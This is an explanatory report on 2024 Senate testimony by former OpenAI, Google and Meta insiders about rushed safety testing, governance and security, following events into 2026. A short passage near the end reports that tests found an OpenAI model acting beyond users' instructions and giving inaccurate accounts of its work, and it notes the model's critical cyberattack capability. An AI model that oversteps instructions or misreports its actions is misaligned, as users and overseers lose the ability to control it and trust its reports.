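# Senate Testimony by Former AI Company Insiders on Developers' Safety Practices

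## Who testified in September 2024, and what had AI developers promised before?

On 17 September 2024, three former employees and one former board member of large AI developers testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee about how those companies handled safety. Helen Toner had sat on the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and William Saunders had done research there. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The hearing was titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives".

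The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals with online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. *Oversight of AI* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing page, lists a two o'clock start in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Blumenthal administered the oath, each witness read a short opening statement, and senators asked questions in five-minute rounds. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, names Blumenthal, Hawley, Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn as the seven senators who took part. Attendance was patchy, and for the last stretch Blumenthal was the only senator asking questions.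 Hawley had chaired earlier while Blumenthal was away for a floor vote.

This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to the announcement from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a critical study of industry influence on the hearings, counts 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony across all six. Its witness list includes 17 people who testified before September 2024, eight of whom were technology company executives at the time, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

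Both senators gave that history as their reason for calling former staff. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published in Tech Policy Press, is a lightly edited text of the session. Blumenthal told the panel that they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues". Hawley said the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". He said that hearing from former insiders meant the subcommittee could start to test the executives' promises.

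### What a Senate hearing can settle

A Senate hearing is a weak way to test a claim. Senators use hearings to gather information for bills and to put statements on the public record. No judge presides, and the committee does not rule on whose account is true. It cannot fine a company or order it to change its conduct. Witnesses who knowingly lie under oath can face prosecution, which gives sworn testimony more weight than an interview. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had no one on the panel to contradict the four witnesses, and no lawyer who could cross-examine them. Five minutes is also little time to press witnesses on how they know something.

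The hearing records contain more than oral testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the printed volume for the subcommittee's hearing a year earlier, includes prepared statements, written answers to senators' later questions and items that senators submitted. In September 2024 Blumenthal likewise entered the full written statements and several outside studies into the record. Written and oral testimony sometimes differ slightly. Saunders wrote that OpenAI had prioritised "deployment over rigor" but said "speed of deployment over rigor" at the hearing. He also wrote of hundreds of other "engineers" who could have bypassed the company's access controls, but spoke of hundreds of other "employees". The published transcript contains errors, such as "San Altman" for OpenAI's chief executive, so the written statement is the safer guide to exact wording where the two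 overlap.

None of the four witnesses attached internal company documents to a written statement. They offered recollections, professional judgement and public material, and senators had to take the recollections largely on trust.

### Altman's testimony and the White House commitments

Hawley most wanted to test a promise from 16 May 2023, when Altman testified at the first hearing in the series alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the New York University professor Gary Marcus. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that before releasing each new version of a model, OpenAI "conducts extensive testing, engages external experts for feedback", adjusts the model's behaviour using human ratings of its answers, and sets up safety and monitoring systems. His example was GPT-4, then the company's newest model, which OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving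 before release. Outside specialists had red-teamed it, meaning they tried to draw harmful output from it, in areas that included disinformation and weapons. A separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

Altman also said in his statement that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls", had planned for threats from its own staff, and had built controls to prevent and detect the copying of models. He said it did not share the weights of its most powerful models with anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. According to Altman, a nonprofit board with an independent majority oversaw the business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial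 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. Toner was a member of that board at the time.

Altman also asked for regulation. In his written statement, he proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, with internal and external testing before release and the results made public. He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit such models, according to Fortune (2025).

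As a promise, the passage on testing is vague. It describes what OpenAI did but doesn't specify a minimum number of weeks, a list of required tests, or a result that would stop a launch. The only figure that could be used to judge a later release is the six months spent on GPT-4, which Altman gave as an illustration rather than a standard. The words Hawley read back in September 2024 went further than the written text, crediting OpenAI with "detailed reviews and independent audits" by external experts where the written version mentioned only their feedback. Hawley asked Toner, a former director, whether the description was accurate. According to Hendrix's transcript, she replied that one could accurately characterise the company's activities that way, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives drive the decision. Although Hawley had invited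 her to contradict Altman, she objected that the statement could be true of a company that tested too little, not that it was false.

On 21 July 2023, two months after Altman's appearance, the White House announced a wider set of voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The September 2024 witnesses came from three of these companies. In the announcement, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the companies committed to internal and external security testing of AI systems before release, carried out in part by independent experts. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual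 property, work on watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

The commitments were narrower than the headlines suggested. Where they mention particular systems, an accompanying White House document limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out this limit within days. Read literally, it excludes every model already on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its handling of that launch can be judged against Altman's description of it, but not against commitments the company had not yet made. No law enforced the commitments. A company that skipped a test would face embarrassment if somebody found out, and its own employees were best placed to do so.

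Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, called the White House commitments positive steps but insufficient, and he said at the hearing that there had been "very little clear progress" towards what the companies had promised. To argue for binding law, he appended quotations from ten chief executives who had called for regulation, including Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and concluded that they do not trust themselves to self-regulate. The quotations do not establish this, because an executive may want rules mainly to bind rivals or, as Harris himself warned, may favour regulation in general while the company's lobbyists work against each actual bill.

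### From the boardroom to the witness table

Between those promises and the hearing, several people left OpenAI and began to speak publicly about the company. In November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, resigned. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, a remark that Hawley quoted at the hearing. Saunders resigned in February 2024. In May 2024 Jan Leike left for Anthropic. He had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI more capable than people and which the company dissolved after he left. He wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities and was concerned that "we aren't on a trajectory" to solve the safety problems ahead. Later that month Toner and McCauley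 argued in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had not kept it aligned with the public good, as Channel Futures reported in *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, published an open letter headed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders signed it and attached the full text to his testimony, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. The signatories reasoned from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious different risks are. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee them effectively, employees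 are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects those who report illegal acts, which many of the feared risks are not. The letter called on companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding economic benefits an employee has already earned.
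- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

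The last principle is the contentious one because it asks a company to tolerate leaks. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should use it first. They held that until then, staff should remain free to go to the public.

In the summer of 2024, before the September hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman. They compared the warnings in the insiders' letter with his 2023 testimony that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including external testing before release.

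### The four witnesses

| Witness | Inside role | Period | Position in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | 2021 to November 2023 | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University policy centre |
| William Saunders | Researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, later Superalignment | Three years, to February 2024 | Appeared as a former OpenAI employee |
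| Margaret Mitchell | Research scientist at Google; founded its Ethical AI team | From 2016 to 2021 | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face |
| David Evan Harris | Facebook and Meta, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams | 2018 to 2023 | Senior policy adviser, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy; teaching at UC Berkeley |

Blumenthal oversimplified when he told the four witnesses that all of them had left their companies over concerns about commitment to safety. Saunders wrote that he resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. The other three gave no such reason in their written statements, and Google dismissed one of them, Mitchell, in February 2021.

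Toner was the most senior of the witnesses, but her view of the company was in some ways the most restricted. Her complaint about inaccurate information is central to her account because directors learn about a company mostly from its managers. She was also the witness most visibly bound by duties of confidence. When Hawley asked about the safety processes inside OpenAI, she agreed to elaborate only as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and Blumenthal acknowledged the same limits. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes a career spent mainly on policy, with eight years of work on AI, including a period in Beijing and five years in the leadership of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which she helped to found in 2019. The statement draws on that research, her contacts across the industry and her two and a half years on the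 board, and it does not always make clear which of these supports a given sentence. She was also not a neutral party. Axios, in *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), described her as one of the leaders of the failed effort to oust Altman. Having lost that fight, she had reasons to present his record unfavourably, though she also had better grounds than most for judging it.

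Saunders worked several levels further down, among the technical staff, and reported to Leike for much of his time there. He had left seven months before the hearing, the most recently of the four, and had worked on the subject under discussion, developing techniques to help people understand and control AI systems. He could speak with authority about his team and the computer systems he used every day. Deciding when to ship a product was a different job, though, and when he described how OpenAI set launch dates, he gave few details about which launch he meant or how he had learned of it. He had already taken a public position by signing the June letter. If anything, he had a financial interest in staying silent, since he testified that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or lose their equity.

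Mitchell's testimony is limited mainly by when she left Google, some 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She could describe the company's culture and incentives from 2016 until she left, but had no inside view of the chatbots it later hurried out in response. Her *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) is mostly a technical argument about documentation and training data, subjects on which she had published widely and already addressed legislators, including at a Senate forum in November 2023. She attached a "strong caveat" that she was not a regulator. Her current employer was another complication, though she appeared in a personal capacity, because Hugging Face hosts AI models that other people have built and released openly. During the hearing Harris criticised the company for continuing to host versions of an image generator that researchers had linked to child abuse images in its training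 data, but said he did not expect Mitchell to answer for her employer. She said that she had not known about this and would like to follow up.

Harris came closest to being a professional advocate. According to Just Security's *David Harris*, he had been a research manager at Facebook, where he worked on election interference, the protection of public figures and ethical AI. Harris wrote that his priority since leaving had been "the passage of binding and enforceable AI regulation". He had helped draft two California bills on election deepfakes that were awaiting the governor's signature when he testified, and he praised the two senators' outline for an AI law. He had trained as a sociologist and told the subcommittee that AGI was outside his field. His experience was at least as much in a social media company's handling of elections and content as in the development of AI models.

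Hawley's contrast between executives with money at stake and insiders without it is therefore only partly right. The four witnesses had little to gain from a favourable account, but two of them worked in AI policy, one worked for a company that any rule on open models would affect, and all four already favoured some form of government action. The panel also included no former employee who thought a company had handled safety well. This doesn't make the testimony false, but it does make the witnesses' agreement on what Congress should do weak evidence. Their specific claims about what they saw deserve more attention.

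### What the witnesses saw, heard and read

Readers can weigh each statement by how the speaker could know it. Saunders's claim that for long periods he could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4, is first-hand, because it concerns systems he worked with while at the company. He made it under oath, and OpenAI could produce records if he was wrong. Harris could also speak from experience about what his teams at Meta did, as could Mitchell about the team she founded at Google.

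Other statements were secondhand. Toner told Hawley that people in several AI companies had asked for outside rules to help them slow down. Harris recalled a friend of a friend at Facebook who avoided safety teams because preventing a problem leaves nothing to show in a performance review. Such accounts are evidence of employees' attitudes, and the evidence is stronger when several witnesses from different companies report the same attitude, as they did about promotion. But the senators could not question the original speakers, and remarks can change when they are retold.

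Some of the testimony repeated what the witnesses had read. Harris used the words "it has been reported" when he said that Twitter had cut 81 per cent of its staff. Most of the sources for his written statement are newspaper articles and reports by campaign groups and research organisations, which senators could have read themselves. Repeating a news story under oath shows only that an informed person finds it credible, and does not make the story more reliable.

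Toner's testimony shows why it is hard to separate firsthand knowledge from secondhand. Asked for examples of internal safeguards failing, she cited public reporting that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve such releases. She was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she may well have known about the release directly and cited the press because she was not free to cite anything else. Her second example was the rushed launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. She had left the board six months earlier and was clearly relying on others. She gave both examples in the same answer and in much the same tone.

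Saunders testified that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The resignations are public record. He could observe the struggle for resources himself until February 2024, but for the three months before Leike left, he relied on what former colleagues told him or wrote.

Forecasts need separate treatment, because even an insider cannot observe the future. Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more, and said that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. He was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but the figure itself is an estimate, and his fellow witnesses did not all share its premises. Mitchell told the same senators that she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence.

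## Did launch dates decide how much safety testing OpenAI did?

There is good evidence that OpenAI set the launch date for its May 2024 model, GPT-4o, before it had any test results, because a member of its safety staff described the schedule to reporters. There is weaker evidence for Saunders and Toner's broader claim that this was a habit at OpenAI or across the industry. Related disputes concern a test in India that skipped a safety review, and whether Altman told colleagues the truth about such reviews.

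### How a date can set the amount of testing

Saunders made the claim most directly when Blumenthal asked whether companies reward safety work or speed. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said that OpenAI would often start telling customers "we're going to ship by this date". He said the company decided how much safety work to do only after it had picked the date, and that this decision was "subject to office politics".

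If a company promises customers a launch date before deciding which tests a model must pass, the testers get whatever days are left, and anyone who wants more time has to ask a manager to break the promise. If the company decides on the tests first, a slow test or a worrying result delays the launch.

Saunders did not say which launches he meant. In a podcast interview before the hearing, he had described the same pattern as "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left OpenAI in February 2024, so anything he saw firsthand happened before GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4 while he worked there, but that launch does not fit his description well, given the six months of work before release that Altman had cited. Saunders said only that this happened "often", and he may have been thinking of smaller releases.

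Toner reached a similar conclusion by argument. In her written statement, she said that "in some companies" launch dates determine "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand", when the launch should wait until a model meets a definite safety standard. She asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She argued that nobody has an agreed method for measuring the risk a model poses, and that the existing ways of making models safer are makeshift. Companies also face heavy pressure to beat rivals to market and to please investors. Such a company has strong reasons to hurry and no clear standard that would make it stop, so the launch date determines how much testing it does. This explains how even a well-meaning company could test too little, but it isn't evidence that any particular company did.

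Two sentences later, Toner added that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line", so a reader could take the passage as a description of OpenAI. At the hearing, she described a safety team that receives a product "a couple of weeks before a launch deadline" and has to make it as good as it can. She was more careful there, saying that she was drawing on public reports and on what she had heard across the industry, and was not trying to refer to specific incidents at OpenAI. Her description of the safety team therefore shouldn't count as testimony about OpenAI.

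Her premise that companies lack a clear bar was also less true of OpenAI by then than it had been. In December 2023 the company had introduced its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a written policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release them. OpenAI called it a "living document", meaning that the company expected to revise it. Staff were to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

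That sets a bar on paper, but it works only if staff have time to determine whether a model is above or below it. OpenAI said it would evaluate all its frontier models and also run tests during training each time the effective computing power doubled. Anthropic's comparable policy relied on a safety margin, which meant it did not have to test the final version of a model. OpenAI had no such margin, and its decisive tests could begin only when a model was nearly finished. Once managers had fixed the launch date, any delay in finishing the model reduced the time left for testing.

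### The week before GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first big launch under the new policy. OpenAI released it, with a much-publicised voice assistant, the day before a Google event. Toner told the subcommittee that OpenAI knew the event might upstage the launch. Two months later The Washington Post published an account of the testing, which the Sun Journal republished in full. The Post's account relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

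They said some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet the date OpenAI's leaders had set. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite employees' complaints. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a celebration. One of the three said OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Many employees had expected the model to pass, and were dismayed mainly that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

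OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, spoke anonymously and confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the company was rethinking its approach because this was not the best way to do it.

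The representative also described the team's preparations. In April he warned company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs a few weeks ahead and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and advises leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

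The two sides agreed that the tests took a week and that the launch date was fixed. They disagreed about whether a week was enough, and neither gave outsiders a way to judge. No one quoted pointed to a dangerous capability that the tests had missed.

Under the fallback plan, a bad result would have kept the new version off the market, which supports Held. But OpenAI would still have launched something on the promised day, so this was the kind of scheduling Saunders described, with a precaution added. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is arguably more troubling than the week itself, because the people who had to interpret the test scores knew in advance that they would have to hurry.

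OpenAI also said, in a 2024 safety update, that more than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o's risks. This doesn't contradict the staff, because their complaint was about the preparedness tests squeezed in just before launch, whereas the company used the experts' work to build evaluations around weaknesses in earlier versions of the model. The week of preparedness tests can't be compared directly with the six months for GPT-4, which covered all of that model's evaluation and improvement.

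The Post's report prompted five senators to demand details from OpenAI, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

### The release in India

Microsoft was more responsible than OpenAI for the unapproved release in India that Toner cited to the subcommittee. She said it reached tens of thousands of users while Microsoft was preparing for the launch of GPT-4, in the "early days" of the Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. It said they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in another product, and had reviewed GPT-4 this way. By that account, the process was about a year old at the time of the release in India.

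Futurism reported in 2023 that Microsoft had tested a chatbot version of Bing in India at the end of 2022, more than two months before the Western launch. By late November, some testers were posting on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum about the chatbot's odd behaviour. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the chat feature, code-named Sydney, was "based on earlier models" and that testing had begun more than a year before. Semafor criticised the company for not disclosing the Indian test at first.

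The allegation about the safety board only became public in June 2024, when The New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had run the Indian test without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it corrected itself, saying that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later. In August, Warren and Trahan repeated the charge in their letter to Altman. The Verge (2024) summarised their version as a 2022 test of an unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of Bing.

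Microsoft's correction confirms the main part of Toner's account. She described a launch to tens of thousands of people, while Microsoft described small trials and an early version. Both descriptions could be fair, since a small share of a search engine's users can still be a lot of people. The episode shows that a partner with a big launch ahead could skip a joint safety check, and that the check depended on the partner's cooperation. It doesn't show that OpenAI shortened its own tests to meet a date.

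### What Altman told his colleagues

Hawley asked Toner to elaborate on her charge that Altman had misinformed OpenAI's directors about safety processes. She replied that one process she had in mind was the Deployment Safety Board, along with Microsoft's breach of it. She did not say what Altman had told the directors, or when.

Toner accepted that Altman's 2023 assurance on testing could be called accurate, but explained how a company can keep such a promise and still do little. Once the company has written the commitment down, its managers decide what information to share and with whom, who attends which meetings, and whether safety staff help plan a product or first see it near the end. Any of these choices may be consistent with the commitment's wording. She praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework, but said that people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply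 with it. She also mentioned reports that the company had reassigned the respected expert it had brought in to run the preparedness team.

Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research advanced. If its most aggressive predictions were right, she had "serious concerns", and if they were wrong she was "somewhat less concerned". Toner had voted to remove Altman, and a friendly senator was inviting her to condemn him, so her restraint makes her more believable. But she did not tell the subcommittee that OpenAI's testing was inadequate for the models it then had.

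OpenAI answered Toner's charge about the board mainly by citing a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. According to OpenAI, the directors had not removed him out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct had not required his removal. When Toner repeated her criticism that May, the new chair, Bret Taylor, cited the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept her and McCauley's claims and had found Altman forthcoming.

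That reply is weaker than it looks. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article, the investigation did not produce a written report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the findings. That description covers why the directors fired Altman, but Toner's charge is about whether he had told them the truth about safety processes. He could have misinformed them about a safety review even if they fired him for another reason, and misleading directors about anything is an obvious way to lose their trust. Taylor and Summers could vouch only for how Altman treated them after they joined.

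More evidence came in 2026 from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* describes recorded testimony by Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive in November 2023. She said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Peters' *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety* reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

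McCauley also gave a deposition, in which she identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to launch it in India without review, according to an article reposted on Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all, Piedmont Exedra reported. But TokenFeed, a less reliable source, reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the board saw the model anyway. If that is correct, Altman's statement was false but the review still took place. McCauley's reference to India may concern a separate incident from Microsoft's 2022 test there, which took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo existed, or a reporter may have confused the two.

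OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati also has an interest, because she founded a rival AI company after she left. But she had been one of Altman's most senior executives, and she testified under oath about a conversation she took part in. Her example concerns what he told a colleague, so it does not prove what he told the directors, but it describes the same sort of falsehood about the same safety board. Toner's charge rested largely on her own word in September 2024 and is considerably more credible now.

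### Was o1 a first step towards biological weapons risk?

Saunders cited a new OpenAI system, o1, to show the subcommittee what hurried testers might miss. He called it "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left OpenAI before its release, so he was relying on what the company had published.

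The claim matches OpenAI's safety report on o1, which came out five days before the hearing. The company rated early versions of the model medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and gave the same reason as Saunders in almost the same words. But Saunders left out that OpenAI considered the added risk limited, because people with that expertise already know a great deal. He also left out OpenAI's statement that the models did not enable non-experts to make biological weapons, since they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. The company's rules allowed the release of models rated medium.

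Calling o1 "first" is fair among OpenAI's own models, since OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low in the same category a month earlier. The o1 report could not establish that o1 was first among all developers' systems. A senator who heard only the short version could well have been more alarmed than the evidence justified.

The example also doesn't fit well with the complaint about rushed tests, because OpenAI's tests found the capability and the company published the result. Saunders acknowledged that OpenAI had "pioneered aspects" of this kind of testing. He was worried about the next model, where a missed capability might matter more.

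He was right about the trend. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the framework's high-risk level for biology. The concern was now "novice uplift", or giving people with little scientific knowledge the ability to make dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said AI was not yet creating entirely new biological threats. A month later, OpenAI applied its high-risk safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution.

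### Testing times and rules in 2025

Despite Held's promise of more time, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, when testers of earlier models had had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But finding some dangerous capabilities requires a skilled person to keep trying new approaches, and automation shortens that work much less.

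OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework the same month. According to The Decoder, the company planned automated tests that could keep up with rapid updates to its models. The plan was probably both an adaptation to a faster product cycle and an admission that the release schedule now shaped the testing.

The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the low and medium levels and kept high and critical. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with high capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For a critical model, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The old rule tied release to a score after safeguards, while the new one ties it to a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. There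 is a decent argument for the change, because a model's raw ability matters less than what users can do with it. But a judgement is easier to adjust than a score when a launch date is close, and this kind of discretion worried Toner.

Fortune (2025) reported that, under a new clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements. Experts on AI safety and security were split on the update, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Saunders and Toner had both told senators that competition pushes companies to lower their standards, and the clause makes a rival's release a possible reason for OpenAI to relax its requirements.

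Other evidence from 2025 suggests that launch dates did not always decide how much safety testing OpenAI did. In July, Altman postponed the release of a model with openly available weights, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests. Before the launch, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI says that it then had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It did not ask them to repeat the retraining because that needed so many resources. Openly released weights cannot be recalled, which gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to be careful, so this case may be a poor guide to its ordinary launches.

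### Astra and the cancelled release of 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI no longer had sole control over its launch dates. The White House demanded safety checks on its GPT-5.6 model, and the launch slipped. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) quotes Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. By Toner's account, some company staff had wanted this kind of outside check, although this one came from the executive branch rather than from a law passed by Congress.

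OpenAI was also changing its internal rules. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to that view only the night before. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that later that month the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced new monitoring, which added about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

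On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating meant that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company said it would need stronger safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to critical capabilities. Saunders had warned senators about the same thing in 2024. He said the worst problems would come if companies did not prepare, waited "until the last minute" and then badly wanted to ship a system before they had settled the rules for it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its finding within a day, but it was revising its rules while the model that had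 triggered them was waiting for release, which comes close to what Saunders described.

There is also a dispute over who was doing the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company denied this and said the team remains. An outsider can't tell how much the reorganisation changed without knowing how many people still do the work and what authority they have.

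The best evidence against the pattern the witnesses described came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Kapoor reported in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's tests had found that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). If Saunders's account described every launch, testers would have had to work within the time available and OpenAI would have released something on schedule. Instead, a test result overrode the release plan. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A harder test would be a model that sells well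 and is dangerous only in the hands of a few users.

On the same day as the reports of the cancellation, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. With GPT-4o, employees had instead objected that they had too few days to test a chatbot. A model that can break into computer systems may do harm during testing, so extra time makes it safer only if someone is watching it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described keeping models in sealed-off computing environments during research and monitoring them closely once the company's own staff begin to use them.

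## Did OpenAI neglect security and preparation for more capable systems?

Sealing models off also makes them harder to steal, and Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI had not made this a priority while he worked there. There is little public evidence for this beyond his sworn testimony. He also said that OpenAI did not give its long-term safety researchers the resources they needed. That claim is much better supported, because about six people told a reporter the same thing and OpenAI's defence depends on a generous reading of its own promise.

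### Who could have taken GPT-4

According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other employees "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems", including GPT-4.

Access controls determine which staff can open which files. Saunders described ways around them, which is arguably worse than a company knowingly giving hundreds of people access, since managers would then at least know who had it. He did not say that anyone had taken a model, or that an outside hacker could have taken one. But a spy who tricked an employee into revealing a password might have been able to use the same flaws.

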